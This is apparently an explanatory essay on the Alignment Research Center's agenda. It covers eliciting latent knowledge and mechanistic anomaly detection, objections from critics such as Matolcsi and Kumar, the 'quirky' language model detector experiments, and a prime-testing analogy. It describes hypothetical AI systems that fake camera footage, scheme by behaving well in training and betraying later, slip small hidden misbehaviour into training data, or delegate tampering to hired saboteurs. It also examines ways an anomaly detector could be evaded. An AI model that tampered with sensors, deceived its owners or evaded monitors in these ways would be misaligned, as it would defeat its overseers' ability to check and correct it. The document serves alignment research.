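Christiano answers the charge of vagueness by comparing ARC's work with theoretical computer science. A theorist might also begin with a vaguely described hard case, such as a graph made of two dense clusters with two connections between them, but could then list every point and connection in the graph. Nobody could write down every fact about a world in which an AI disempowers people. Christiano accepts that being able to list every detail gives theorists a firmer sense of what counts as a hard case, but he thinks the difference is usually one of degree.

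He finds a closer parallel in early cryptography. Researchers began with informal stories about how someone might learn something about a secret. They gradually arrived at definitions such as semantic security, which means roughly that seeing an encrypted message doesn't help anyone with limited computing power to work out anything about its contents. Work on zero-knowledge proofs, which establish that a statement is true without revealing anything else, also began with intuitive ideas of "cheating" and "learning" that researchers formalised later.

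A reader asked why cryptography didn't make Christiano more pessimistic, since real systems have failed after analyses that supposedly showed they were secure. He replied that theorists can usually describe possible attacks on a real system, and that the main problem is people not giving security enough priority. He said he might become more pessimistic if he went through cases where the analysis had been wrong in subtle and surprising ways. He also doubted that the comparison was exact, because alignment is more about not creating an adversary in the first place.

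The comparison shows that a field can begin with informal stories and still become rigorous, but not that work on ARC's problem will. Once cryptographers have a definition, they can check whether a particular attack violates it, and sometimes prove that no scheme of a certain kind is secure. Christiano and colleagues do not expect a formal definition of ELK until someone solves it, and until then "the ultimate arbiter is human judgment". They list several signs that a model knows the right answer, but concede that even if a model showed all of them, people could still dispute whether it did.

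They reply that this ambiguity has not yet mattered, because the existing proposals fail in clear cases. That is reasonable when the breaker is attacking a method that someone has described. But a claim that a counterexample is irreducible also covers methods that nobody has invented. Without definitions precise enough for a proof, the claim depends on other people's failure to think of a method that overcomes it.

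Vague definitions can also make it too easy to dismiss a counterexample. Suppose an AI disempowers humanity without, in any clear sense, knowing that it is doing so. Someone could dismiss this case by saying that it isn't an alignment failure. The Alignment Research Center advises against this while "knowledge" is such a vague concept.

Extra assumptions raise the same problem. One reader thought alignment researchers were far too reluctant to make them. He would assume, for example, that the risk of certain mistaken predictions is low, then use simulations and experiments to make the assumption more credible. This could rule out many failure stories, but some risk would remain. Christiano wants anyone who rules out a story to state exactly what they are assuming and explain why the story is unrealistic enough to excuse the failure. He gives no general test for how unrealistic a story must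 be.

### Failed experiments

Suppose a laboratory tries one of the proposals for ELK and the reporter gives false answers. The model might have been too small, the labels might have had too many mistakes, or a penalty might have been too low. The builder can change any of these and try again. The experiment shows that one version failed under one set of conditions, whereas a counterexample has to explain why the failure would remain after the builder's repairs.

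OpenAI's robot arm fooled only a single camera. To turn that experiment into a counterexample to better sensors in general, the breaker has to argue that a more capable system could fool any set of cameras the developer installed. An experiment in which a proposed method works, on the other hand, may not refute the breaker's story, which could concern a much more capable model than the one tested.

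Experiments can still settle parts of a story. Christiano expects most alignment methods to depend on quantities that someone has to measure. An argument on paper might show that aligned training costs only a limited amount more than ordinary training, but the difference between 1.01 times as much and 101 times as much matters greatly. If it costs 101 times as much, the breaker can argue that the method is uncompetitive. If a current model can already do some task, later models probably can too, so the breaker can no longer rely on a story in which they can't.

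Christiano also expects experiments to uncover unanticipated failures and ways that real systems differ from the theory. The breaker would then have to work out why the failure happened and whether other versions of the method would fail for the same reason.

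## What if tampering and genuine success have the same explanation?

If the usual explanation for a diamond appearing on camera also accounts for a theft with faked footage, mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) has nothing to flag, and the owner would approve the theft however good the detector was. This is worse for ARC than a case where tampering has its own mechanism but no efficient test can detect it, because there is no difference in mechanism for a test to find.

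### The claim behind the method

In a comment on the Alignment Research Center's 2022 post about MAD, Ramana Kumar doubted that anyone could produce such a case. The breaker would need a predictor that correctly forecasts a safe-looking diamond, knows the diamond is not safe, and still makes its forecast for the usual reason. Kumar argued that the last two conditions conflict. If the predictor knows the diamond is in danger, that knowledge is part of why it makes the forecast, so the usual explanation can't apply. ARC seemed to have defined "knowing" in a way that guaranteed success, and Kumar called the approach unfalsifiable.

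Christiano replied that the approach could fail because ARC might not find a suitable definition of an explanation, a test of whether an explanation applies to a particular input, or an efficient way to find explanations. The approach also depends on what he called a "fuzzier philosophical claim". He claims that if all the small heuristic arguments that account for the model's behaviour in training also account for its behaviour on a new input, the model does not know that anything strange is going on. MAD needs this to be true because the owner treats a plan as safe once all the arguments apply to it.

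The technical steps are easier to judge, since an algorithm either finds explanations or doesn't. But nobody has a definition of "know" that would allow a proof of Christiano's claim, and the claim is hard even to assess until ARC settles what counts as a heuristic argument. The claim covers only what the model knows. If the model is wrong about what the cameras will show, Christiano is much less worried, because the developer can correct it with new data.

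Christiano thinks people can look for counterexamples in the meantime without using the word "know". A counterexample would be a plausible story in which training produces a model that carries out a complex plan to tamper with the sensors, and no heuristic argument separates the tampering from the normal case. Finding one explanation that covers both would not be enough. He accepts that such explanations exist, and they are not a problem as long as some other explanation covers the training cases but not the tampering.

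Kumar had suggested that ARC's explanation would concern the circuits inside the predictor, which might not track diamonds the way people do. On every training example, a group of circuits might act as if objects stay put, but on a new input it might fail and predict an undisturbed diamond when something else has happened. Vikrant Varma, another commenter, imagined a robber who exploits the predictor's alien concept of object persistence.

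Christiano asked what would be happening in the vault, such as whether the robber had left a fake, put up a screen, or done something people have no words for. He also asked what circuit would naturally produce both the ordinary forecast and this one. Neither commenter supplied the details. Christiano allowed the predictor to be as strange as possible and the example to use made-up physics, but he couldn't construct a case himself and thought it plausible that none exists. This is only weak evidence for his claim, since nobody had a definition of "explanation" to check an example against.

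### A planner that looks for good footage

Whichever plan the vault's planner chooses, the diamond appears on camera because the planner looked for a plan that would make it appear. That explanation applies equally to a plan that locks the door and a plan that puts a screen in front of the lens. If faking the footage is easier than protecting the diamond, as the Alignment Research Center warns it may be, the planner could easily choose a plan that fakes it.

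ARC tries to keep the two explanations distinct by asking why the predictor forecasts a diamond, rather than why the planner chose the plan. Usually, the predictor forecasts a diamond because light from an undisturbed diamond reaches the camera. That explanation doesn't cover a screen that shows the camera a picture of a diamond, so the detector can flag it.

The separation is harder for a system that learns by trial and error to act directly, with no separate predictor. In his comments on the Alignment Research Center post, Christiano's best guess was to train an extra part of the system to answer questions about what its plan would do, then use MAD to keep the answers honest, though he said he had thought less about this case.

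A vault AI's plan can also include designing another AI or hiring people to do part of the job. David Matolcsi, who worked as a theoretical researcher at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, considers this case in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), a series of posts on his doubts about ARC's plans. The predictor might forecast good footage on the basis that capable agents achieve whatever goal they are given, without working out whether they will guard the door or fake the pictures. Matolcsi thinks it very dangerous to rely on this kind of explanation, because it applies whether or not the agents use legitimate means.

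This comes closer to a shared explanation than the circuits Kumar imagined. If the predictor never computes what the agents will do, the detector has no more detailed explanation to use. Christiano's claim about knowledge could still be true, since the predictor wouldn't know that anything strange was happening, but the owner could lose the diamond anyway.

In a 2026 reply under *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, Christiano agreed that when one AI builds another, both people and the AI that built it would be uncertain whether the new AI was aligned. He said ARC's work does not guarantee that all future systems will be aligned. ARC will try to give automated researchers good alignment techniques, as it does for human researchers, but the automated researchers may still fail. This aim is narrower than guaranteeing the safety of everything that results from a plan, and it doesn't cover the people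 a vault AI might hire, whom nobody can align by training.

### A model that betrays for its usual reason

The shared explanation might instead lie inside the model. The Alignment Research Center's 2022 post describes an imaginary network that learns to predict videos but wants as many paperclips as possible. In training, it concludes that it must predict accurately to survive. Once in use, it decides that false answers would help a robot rebellion, which would lead to more paperclips.

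Matolcsi points out that a scheming model like this always acts for the same reason. It does whatever is most useful at that moment for gaining power in the long run. During training that means being helpful, and later it means betraying its owners. If "the usual reason" is defined broadly enough to include this motive, the betrayal counts as normal. If it is defined much more narrowly, he expects the detector to raise false alarms whenever something unfamiliar happens.

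Varma raised a similar problem in his comments on the Alignment Research Center post. A model might have read about MAD and reasoned deceptively throughout its training, in which case any good explanation of its behaviour would already include the deception. Christiano replied that the explanation could be cut down. Suppose the model considers on every input whether to tell the truth or turn on its owners, and in training always concludes that it should tell the truth. The detector replaces this conclusion with the constant "tell the truth". The reduced explanation still accounts for the model's behaviour in training, because the conclusion never varied. When the model later decides to lie and says the diamond will stay in the vault, the reduced explanation doesn't account for its answer, so the detector flags it.

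This is the same reasoning Xu used for the model that waits until day 50. It works well if the model makes a separate decision about honesty that the detector can hold fixed. It is less clear what the detector should hold fixed if the model never makes that decision and only compares possible answers by how much power each would gain. The same comparison would determine both its answers in training and its eventual betrayal. Matolcsi says he never understood why there had to be a way to flag the betrayal without also flagging many harmless novelties.

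ARC also considers an AI that predicts honestly but suspects it is in a simulation. It might reason that someone built the simulation to influence AIs like itself and will probably introduce errors at a critical moment. Its forecasts would then be sensible up to that moment and badly wrong afterwards, even though it was honestly reporting what it expected. ARC expects MAD to flag this in the same way as deliberate deception, because a belief that had no effect on ordinary forecasts now determines the answer.

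When the detector flags a model, the developer can shut it down and retrain it on the flagged case. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that this may not be enough, because even a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe, or nobody might be able to judge what the model should have done.

### Tampering in the training data

Matolcsi suggests that a scheming model could already take small, invisible subversive actions during training instead of waiting for one large betrayal. Its decision to behave well would then vary from case to case, and an explanation of its training behaviour would have to include some of the misbehaviour. The same problem arises in the vault example if the owner's trusted cases contain tampering that nobody noticed.

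The Alignment Research Center proposes a rule for this in the appendix to its 2022 post. In the simplest case, the diamond appears on camera for N separate reasons, with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N. Some of these reasons may be bad, and the owner doesn't know which. But the owner has chosen the cases carefully enough to be confident that the bad reasons make up no more than a small fraction, ε, of the total. A set of reasons S is "plausibly good" if

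sum of p_k over S ≥ (1 − ε)(p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N).

For each new plan, the detector searches for the plausibly good set that explains as little of the forecast as possible. If some plausibly good set leaves the forecast unexplained, the owner rejects the plan.

Suppose that in 70% of the trusted cases nobody tried to steal the diamond, in 29.9% the locks stopped a robber, and in 0.1% someone secretly tampered with the cameras. If ε is 0.2%, an explanation can leave out tampering and still cover enough of the cases, so the detector flags a new plan that depends on tampering. The explanation has to include the locks, so the detector accepts a plan that uses them.

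If secret tampering made up 1% of the cases, every plausibly good set would have to include it, and the detector would accept it as normal. The owner could raise ε to 2%, but then the detector would also flag any honest defence that accounted for less than 2% of the cases. In an extreme example from ARC, objects stay put for a billion equally common reasons and ε is one in a billion. The detector can leave out any one of those reasons, so it could flag an ordinary case. ARC regards such errors as manageable, because the owner could use a smaller ε or have the AI choose plans so that the reasons for success occur about as often as they did in training.

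Real explanations won't divide into separate reasons so neatly, so ARC hopes to apply the rule to parts of a heuristic argument instead. How well this works depends largely on which parts the detector may leave out. It should be able to drop a whole mechanism, like a term in a sum, but not to pick individual cases arbitrarily.

Even with a good rule, the owner has to know roughly how much tampering the data contains. Matolcsi thinks it is probably impossible to collect cases that are varied enough to be useful but contain no misbehaviour by the AI. If so, the owner has to keep the misbehaviour rare and correctly estimate how common it is, while the AI has a strong reason to hide it.

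Charlie Steiner, another commenter on the Alignment Research Center post, worried that the detector would itself be an AI, which might need a third AI to check it. Christiano replied that there isn't meant to be a second AI. The detector has to find an explanation, then find a part of it that covers nearly all the training cases but not the new one. He said the results of both searches are easy to check, so the owner wouldn't have to trust the program that found them.

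### When an honest defence looks abnormal

A detector strict enough to catch all of this may also reject honest plans. Matolcsi imagines a robber sending a swarm of nanobots to carry off the diamond, when none of the trusted cases involved nanobots. The AI builds its own swarm and shoots down the attackers, and the diamond falls back into place without leaving the vault. The AI has done what the owner wanted, but it is unclear whether the diamond stayed in the vault for the usual reason. Matolcsi finds it hard to believe that any boundary would count this battle as normal and sensor tampering as abnormal.

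The 2022 post describes a milder version of this problem. If nobody tried to steal the diamond in any of the trusted cases, the detector might flag a clever defence against a robber just as it would flag tampering. Vaniver, a commenter on the Alignment Research Center post, thought this was the typical case. For example, if someone wants an AI to invent a cure for a cancer nobody has cured, there are no earlier successes to compare it with.

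Christiano answered that only the patient's healthy appearance *on camera* needs to have the normal explanation, and that the patient can actually be healthy for an unusual reason. The detector should therefore check that the camera reading depends on the patient in the usual way, and accept any earlier cause that doesn't involve tampering. This requires specifying where the patient's health falls in the chain of causes. ARC does not think this is possible with a single sensor, because the patient's health is only one of many events that lead to the final reading.

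According to Matolcsi, everyone at ARC agreed that unfamiliar situations would cause some false alarms. He expected them constantly, perhaps whenever a robber brought a slightly different drill, while his colleagues thought only stranger situations would cause them. He wasn't sure the disagreement was meaningful, since nobody had an algorithm whose false alarms they could count. An ARC researcher who replied to him under *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* listed false alarms among the objections that seemed most serious.

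The Alignment Research Center (ARC) argued in 2022 that mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) could still be useful. An AI might still find plans that no human could understand, as long as the diamond appeared on camera for the usual reason. And if the danger is a scheming model, people can examine each unfamiliar situation that the detector flags. But to solve the vault problem, the detector has to keep working in situations unlike those in the trusted set. According to ARC, a variant of MAD called safe distillation avoids the need to define an anomaly but requires a formal specification of the knowledge people want to elicit.

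### Removing half the plan

The Alignment Research Center's proposed answer, in the appendix to its 2022 post, begins with a second sensor. A camera films the diamond, which sits on a pressure plate. If nobody tries to steal the diamond, or if the AI stops the robber, both sensors give good readings because the diamond is safe. To hide a theft, a robber has to interfere with the camera and the plate separately. The two good readings still have a common cause, but now it is the robber's plan.

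The detector would look for an explanation that covers nearly all the agreement between the two sensors in the trusted cases. For the new plan, the explanation must also account separately for why the camera looks good and why the plate looks good. Among the explanations that do this, the detector would pick the one that accounts for as little of the sensors' *agreement* as possible.

For a new and clever defence, such an explanation has to include the step from the defence to the diamond being safe. It already needs the step from a safe diamond to matching sensors to account for the trusted cases, so it also explains why the sensors agree. For tampering, it can include the robber's effects on the camera and the plate but leave out the link that makes their readings match. The agreement is then unexplained, so the detector flags the plan.

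Matolcsi describes what seems to be a descendant of this idea, based on the fragility of tampering. A plan that fakes the footage has to fool every camera, so if the AI carries out only half of it, the cameras may contradict each other. Half of an honest defence may fail to protect the diamond, but the cameras will agree that it has gone. With two cameras, the test looks like this:

| Plan | Forecast with every action | Forecast with half the actions | Decision |
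|---|---|---|---|
| Lock the vault and stop the robber | Both cameras show the diamond | Both cameras show an empty vault | Accept |
| Put a fake picture in front of each camera | Both cameras show the diamond | One camera shows the diamond, the other an empty vault | Reject |

The owner asks the predictor what the cameras would show if the AI carried out only some of the actions, and rejects the plan if any subset gives contradictory footage. The nanobot defence should pass, because half a swarm might let the robber take the diamond, but both cameras would show it missing. The test therefore doesn't depend on whether anyone has used a similar defence before.

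Matolcsi thinks this is a clever idea that might be useful in some cases, but he has four objections. The first is that nobody knows how to carry it out in the way ARC wants. If the AI wrote its plans in English, the owner could delete half the sentences. If it wrote them in a code people couldn't read, the owner could still delete pieces at random, or add noise to the AI's activations, and look for contradictions. Matolcsi finds such experiments very promising, but they don't require heuristic arguments. He never saw a concrete proposal for using an explanation to decide what to remove, and it felt to him as if ARC had tacked the idea on after realising that MAD would fail in unfamiliar situations.

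He may be wrong about the history, as he says himself, and the proposal with the pressure plate already works by leaving out parts of an explanation. But when ARC published the post, it had mostly set that proposal aside until it knew more about how explanations would work.

Matolcsi's next objection is that there are many subsets of actions to check. A plan with 30 actions has more than a billion, and each extra action doubles the number. He isn't very worried about this, because an efficient search might find a contradiction without trying them all.

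Tampering is harder to catch when the plan delegates it, for example by hiring saboteurs. Half of that plan might be a job advertisement that nobody answers, in which case both cameras keep working. If the saboteurs do turn up, they fake both pictures. The cameras don't contradict each other in either case, so the test accepts the plan. The owner could instead remove steps from the explanation, such as "the saboteurs will tamper with the second camera", but these steps may not exist if the prediction is only that the saboteurs will succeed, without any detail about how. Matolcsi also doesn't know what removing a step would do to an honest plan. For example, a successful defence relies on gravity staying constant, and he doesn't know whether deleting that from the explanation would make the cameras contradict each other.

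Matolcsi's last objection concerns a robber who also attacks the cameras. An honest AI would protect the diamond and both cameras. With half of its actions removed, it might protect only one camera, and the robber could fake the picture on the other. The footage from the two cameras would then conflict, so the owner would reject an honest plan. He reports that ARC acknowledges this weakness and has not proposed a solution.

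Delegation is the bigger threat to safety, because in that case the owner approves a theft. When the robber attacks the cameras, the mistake is a false alarm. That is still serious, because any competent robber might attack them, and the owner would then have to reject the plans that defend them.

Christiano still believes that explanations will help people write training objectives that refer to the causes of what they observe. But he says in *Returning to ARC* that ARC hasn't spent much time developing this idea recently, because he expects the main obstacle to be finding explanations at all. He similarly told Vaniver in 2022 that if the approach failed, it would most likely be because ARC couldn't define or find explanations. Working in that order may be sensible, but it means the fragility test isn't defined precisely enough to try.

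### Experiments on "quirky" language models

Some researchers have tested simpler forms of MAD without waiting for ARC to define a reason. *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* presents such work as a complement to ARC's theory. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained models to answer questions in two different ways and checked whether detectors could identify which one a model was using.

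The researchers adapted a collection of datasets on subjects such as arithmetic, city populations and the sentiment of a text. They fine-tuned two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, on each dataset. The models learned to answer correctly when a prompt contained the name Alice and to use a faulty rule of thumb, which is sometimes right, when it contained the name Bob.

A detector could succeed just by recognising the name, so Johnston and colleagues used 16 names that went with Alice's behaviour and 16 that went with Bob's. The trusted cases were easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. The test used hard questions with twelve other names of each kind. The detectors therefore had to detect a change in how the model reached its answer even though the names were new and the questions harder.

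Most of the detectors looked for unusual values inside the model. Some measured how far its activations were from those in the trusted cases, allowing for how much each direction normally varied. Others estimated how much each part of the network contributed to the choice between "yes" and "no", and flagged unusual patterns in them. The researchers also tried rephrasing the questions and training a probe to recognise common misconceptions.

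Each detector's score is how often it rates a random Bob case as more anomalous than a random Alice case, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. When the detectors could use only the trusted cases, the best average score across the datasets was 0.852 for Mistral and 0.762 for Llama. A detector based on rephrasing the questions scored only 0.506 on Mistral. When detectors could also use the unlabelled test cases, the best averages rose to 0.936 and 0.791. Using test cases might suit a developer who can tolerate some failures and learn from them, but not one who has to catch the first theft.

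These averages hide large differences between tasks, as four of the datasets show:

| Task | Mistral, average detector | Mistral, best detector | Llama, average detector | Llama, best detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.976 | 0.971 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 |

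Llama learned to behave differently for the two kinds of name on the population and sentiment datasets, but the average detector did about as well as chance on them. On some other datasets, Llama never learned the difference, so there was nothing to detect. No detector worked across all the models and tasks.

The most relevant result for ARC comes from questions on which Alice and Bob give the same answer, so the output alone can't show which method the model used. The best detector on Mistral still scored 0.926 on these questions, compared with 0.964 when the answers differed. Two computations can therefore produce the same answer and leave different traces inside a model, as MAD requires.

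It is less clear that the detectors were responding to the *method*. To choose how to answer, the model must first recognise which kind of name it has seen, and a detector might respond to this recognition instead. When Johnston and colleagues replaced the original single pair of names with many names, the detector they compared scored lower or about the same on every dataset except modular addition. They suspected that detectors had been using the names in the original version. The new test makes it harder to rely on names, but a model could still represent "a Bob-like person" in much the same way for all 16 names.

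The detectors were also more alike than their variety suggests. Across datasets and network layers, the scores of two activation-based methods had a correlation of 0.97. The correlation between an activation-based method and one based on contributions to the answer was only about 0.60, but simply combining the two kinds of information did not improve performance. Neyman had objected that a naive anomaly test gives equal weight to activations that barely affect the output. Measuring contributions to the answer should help with this, but in comparable tests it raised the average for Mistral only from 0.846 to 0.850 and lowered it for Llama from 0.762 to 0.730.

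None of this shows whether tampering and success could share an explanation. The researchers deliberately taught each model two kinds of behaviour, so a successful detector finds a difference they put there. If a detector fails, the model's two methods might share most of their computation, or the detector might have missed a real difference. These failures don't refute ARC's proposal, because the detectors looked for statistical outliers and did not use explanations in ARC's sense. The models also followed faulty rules rather than deceiving strategically, and they had no sensors to tamper with.

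The scores are also weak evidence about the nanobot problem, because they measure how well a detector ranks Bob's hard questions above Alice's hard questions. An owner also has to decide how unusual a case must be before rejecting it. A detector could rank the cases perfectly and still flag all of Alice's hard questions because they don't resemble the easy ones. Johnston and colleagues conclude that simple detectors may be useful where the stakes are low, but that high-stakes uses will probably need better detectors and tests.

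One experiment the Alignment Research Center suggested in 2022 is closer to the vault. A robot moves around a grid, pushing rocks of various colours and weights. A diamond sits on a pressure plate, and two cameras report the colour of whatever is in front of them. After 200 steps, a robber wakes up and tries to push the diamond off the edge. The robot can trap the robber, or it can push diamond-coloured objects in front of the cameras and something of the right weight onto the plate. The detector has to accept the trap and reject the decoys after training only on cases in which the diamond stayed in place. ARC expected ordinary training to solve this quite easily, but thought doing it with MAD would be hard enough to be informative.

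## What if the mechanisms differ but no efficient test separates them?

Even if tampering always has a different mechanism from genuine success, the vault's owner still needs a discriminator, an efficient algorithm that determines which mechanism produced a particular good forecast. Without one, the owner could be certain that faked and honest pictures always have different causes and still have no way to tell which plans fake the picture.

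In ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, Christiano called the hope that people can efficiently find such an algorithm "tractability of discrimination". He had neither a strong argument that this holds in the worst case nor a compelling counterexample. He had mostly glossed over it in earlier work because it seemed uncontroversial that an AI able to predict in detail what happens when someone tampers with a camera could also tell tampering from the real thing. He was inclined to extend the claim to any two clearly different mechanisms, and to look for special features of tampering only if the general claim proved false.

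*Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, a December 2022 post for the Alignment Research Center, looks for a counterexample: a function f that can reach f(x) = 1 in two clearly distinct ways, with no known efficient test to tell them apart. The post has none to offer and says, "I would really love to have such examples."

### What a counterexample needs

Let f(x) = 1 if plan x will make a diamond appear on camera. In the simplest case, f(x) = A(x) or B(x), where A computes whether the diamond will be safe and B computes whether someone will put up a screen. These mechanisms are easy to tell apart, because we can run A and B separately and see which outputs 1. A counterexample needs a program that outputs 1 without computing which reason applies.

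When a reader asked what exactly he had in mind, Christiano described a case with these features:

1. A heuristic argument shows that f(x) = 1 for at least 10% of random inputs.
2. The argument has two steps: 10% of inputs have some property φ, and f(x) = 1 whenever x has φ.
3. No similarly simple argument gets to the 10% without going through φ.
4. No efficient algorithm can check whether a given x has φ.

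The 10% figure is only an illustration. In the vault, φ would be the property that the diamond stays where it is. The third feature makes φ the *reason* for the behaviour. There must also be some inputs without φ for which f(x) = 1, such as plans that tamper with the camera. Two mechanisms are indistinguishable, in the sense that matters to ARC, when they meet all these conditions.

The discriminator can look inside the program. One reader proposed a case that relied on hiding the program's workings. Let g(y, z) = 1 if y = y × z, which is true when z is 1 and also when y is 0. The program f scrambles x with a secret hash function (a procedure that is very hard to reverse), splits the result into y and z, and calculates g. Someone who sees only x and an output of 1 can't tell whether z was 1 or y was 0. Christiano replied that the discriminator sees the calculation itself, including y and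 z. If training builds a secret into f, he is happy to let training build the same secret into the discriminator.

### The Fermat test and the number 561

The best hard case Christiano could offer comes from testing whether a number is prime. Trying every possible divisor of a number with hundreds of digits would take far too long. The Fermat test is a shortcut:

1. Pick a random whole number a smaller than n.
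2. Find the remainder when aⁿ is divided by n. Repeated squaring makes this quick even when n is enormous.
3. Pass n if the remainder is a.

Every prime passes. For example, with n = 7 and a = 3, 3⁷ is 2,187, which is 7 × 312 with a remainder of 3. Most composite numbers (those with smaller factors other than 1) soon fail. With n = 15 and a = 2, 2¹⁵ is 32,768, which leaves a remainder of 8 instead of 2. But 15 passes with a = 4, so it makes sense to try several values of a.

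For a few composite numbers, trying more values does not help. Carmichael numbers pass for every a, and the smallest of them is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. To see why it passes, we need one fact about primes: if p is prime and does not divide a, then aᵖ⁻¹ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p. It follows that a⁵⁶⁰ also leaves a remainder of 1 whenever p − 1 divides 560, and this is true of all three factors of 561:

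| Prime factor p | p − 1 | 560 as a multiple of p − 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 × 280 |
| 11 | 10 | 10 × 56 |
| 17 | 16 | 16 × 35 |

Multiplying by a once more shows that a⁵⁶¹ leaves the same remainder as a when divided by 3, 11 or 17. If one of these primes divides a, both remainders for that prime are 0. So a⁵⁶¹ − a is a multiple of all three primes, and therefore of 561, which means 561 passes the test for every a.

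In general, n passes the test for every a if p − 1 divides n − 1 for each prime factor p, and no prime factor is repeated. The Alignment Research Center post omits the condition on repeated factors, which is necessary. The number 9 meets the other condition, since 2 divides 8, but it fails the test for a = 3, because 3⁹ is a multiple of 9 and 3 is not.

A prime satisfies the rule trivially, because its only prime factor is itself and n − 1 always divides n − 1. For 561, three separate divisions have to leave no remainder, which is a coincidence. Christiano thinks of the test as a factor detector in which everything happens to cancel for a Carmichael number. Such coincidences are rare. There are 78,498 primes below a million and only 43 Carmichael numbers.

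Being prime also seems to be the reason numbers pass the Fermat test. Near a million, about one number in 14 passes, and about one in 14 is prime. Christiano knows of no way to work out how many numbers pass without first working out how many are prime.

### From numbers to cameras

The post draws the comparison with sensors that show smiling human faces:

| Numbers | Cameras |
|---|---|
| Random numbers often pass the Fermat test. | The model often predicts that the cameras will show smiling faces. |
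| People explain this with the idea of a prime. | People explain this with the idea of a happy human. |
| Carmichael numbers pass too. | Plans that tamper with the cameras also lead to smiling faces. |
| Someone searches for a number that passes and also has some property P. | An AI searches for a plan that it can carry out and that leads to smiling faces. |
| The search ends with a Carmichael number. | The search ends with tampering. |

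Carmichael numbers are so rare that random testing will rarely turn one up, but a search for a prime can return one. Suppose we ask a program for a prime between 558 and 562, and it draws numbers from that range until one passes the Fermat test for many values of a. The range contains no primes, so the program will eventually return 561. In Christiano's terms, the problem arises when P is rare among primes but common among composites.

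Something similar could happen to an AI that protects people. ARC expects that if hostile AI systems become more and more sophisticated, protecting people will get harder, until plans that only make people look safe outnumber plans that work. A detector that was almost never wrong about ordinary plans could then be wrong about most of the plans that a powerful search finds. Checking it on a large sample of ordinary plans would not reveal this, just as a thousand random numbers would probably not include 561.

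### Why 561 is only a near miss

The Miller–Rabin test can efficiently show that 561 is composite. It starts from the same calculation as the Fermat test, then checks some of the intermediate steps. If aⁿ⁻¹ leaves a remainder of 1, the test halves the exponent and checks the remainder again. The new remainder is a square root of 1, meaning that its square leaves a remainder of 1. The test keeps halving as long as the remainder is 1 and the exponent is even.

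When n is prime, 1 has only two square roots, which are 1 and n − 1. The reason is that x² − 1 equals (x − 1)(x + 1), and a prime that divides a product must divide one of its parts. When n is a composite number such as 561, there are other square roots, and one of them is likely to turn up. With a = 2, the remainders for 561 are:

| Calculation | Remainder when divided by 561 |
|---|---|
| 2⁵⁶⁰ | 1 |
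| 2²⁸⁰ | 1 |
| 2¹⁴⁰ | 67 |

If 561 were prime, the last remainder would have to be 1 or 560. Instead it is 67, and 67² is 4,489, which is 8 × 561 + 1. This proves that 561 is composite. Since 67² − 1 is 66 × 68, the factors of 561 must be split between those two numbers, and 3 and 11 divide 66 while 17 divides 68. Only 10 of the 560 possible values of a would have made 561 pass the test.

An efficient algorithm can check whether a number is prime, so the fourth feature on Christiano's list is missing. If no such algorithm existed, the Fermat test would be a convincing counterexample. Christiano wonders whether the algorithm exists by luck, or whether anyone who has a test that is nearly always right can strengthen it. If strengthening is always possible, the same might be true for a model that predicts camera footage, but if the algorithm exists by luck, ARC can't count on there being a similar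 one for the model.

### Finding the discriminator

Mathematicians knew the Fermat test long before they had a stronger one. According to Christiano, people learned how to separate primes from Carmichael numbers efficiently only in the 1970s. An AI developer could end up in the same position, with a model that has learned the weak test and no method for finding the stronger one. The stronger tests are also a little more complicated, so they might be much harder to learn through gradient descent.

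In *All of Joe Benton's Comments + Replies*, Benton pointed out that "distinguishing mechanisms" could mean two things. It could mean that, for a given model, some efficient algorithm identifies which mechanism the model uses on an input, or that one efficient procedure can *produce* such an algorithm for any model. Only the second gives a developer something to use. For the Fermat test, people have the first but not the second, because the Miller–Rabin test came from mathematicians' knowledge of numbers and not from a general recipe for improving tests.

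Benton suspected that even the first is false for models in general, but thought it would have to be true of sensor tampering for anyone to have a chance of aligning an AI that might tamper. He was fairly optimistic that tampering has some special feature that would help. Christiano said his overall view was similar, but he wanted to change the second definition because, taken literally, it is too demanding.

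His reason is obfuscation, which means rewriting a program so that it does the same thing but nobody can follow how. If the program "A(x) or B(x)" is obfuscated, there is still an efficient discriminator, which undoes the obfuscation and then checks A and B. But finding that discriminator from the obfuscated program alone may be hopelessly hard, so no procedure can produce a discriminator for every program it is given.

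Christiano doesn't count this against ARC, because the developer trains the model. To produce an obfuscated program, training would have to find the secret key built into that program, and finding the key again for the discriminator should be no harder. This argument assumes that the developer controls the training and can look for a discriminator at the same time. Cryptographers have studied the case where someone else trained the model and wants to hide something in it.

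Christiano would like a procedure that takes the model, an explanation of the mechanism, and a piece of "advice" shorter than the other two combined, and returns a discriminator. The advice contains what can only be learned, and keeping it short is meant to ensure that learning it is no harder than learning the model was. For example, given the Fermat test and suitable advice, the procedure should return a correct test for primes.

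Nobody has such a procedure. Christiano imagines that the advice might point to certain parts of the Fermat test and say "randomise these". He finds this most plausible for another strong test, a randomised version of AKS, which replaces the number a with an expression a + X, where X is an unknown. If n is prime, then

(a + X)ⁿ = a + Xⁿ

once we divide every coefficient by n and keep only the remainder. With n = 3, for example, the left side multiplies out to a³ + 3a²X + 3aX² + X³. The two middle terms are multiples of 3, so they vanish, and a³ leaves the same remainder as a. With n = 561, some of the middle terms survive. One of them is 187a⁵⁵⁸X³, and the equation fails.

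Multiplying out the 561st power in full would be slow, and for a number with hundreds of digits, impossible. The test avoids this by choosing a small number r and treating Xʳ as 1, so the expression never has more than r terms. If n is composite, the two sides still differ with high probability.

The change from a to a + X looks small enough for short advice to describe. Christiano cautions that a short description would not settle the matter, since gradient descent might learn one test easily and struggle with another of the same length. He also recognizes that a general method for strengthening tests is a lot to ask for, because it would have taught people something fundamental about primes that they did not know until the 1970s, without using any facts about numbers. He focuses on primes because they seem the most hopeless case, and success there would make him meaningfully more optimistic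 about the whole conjecture.

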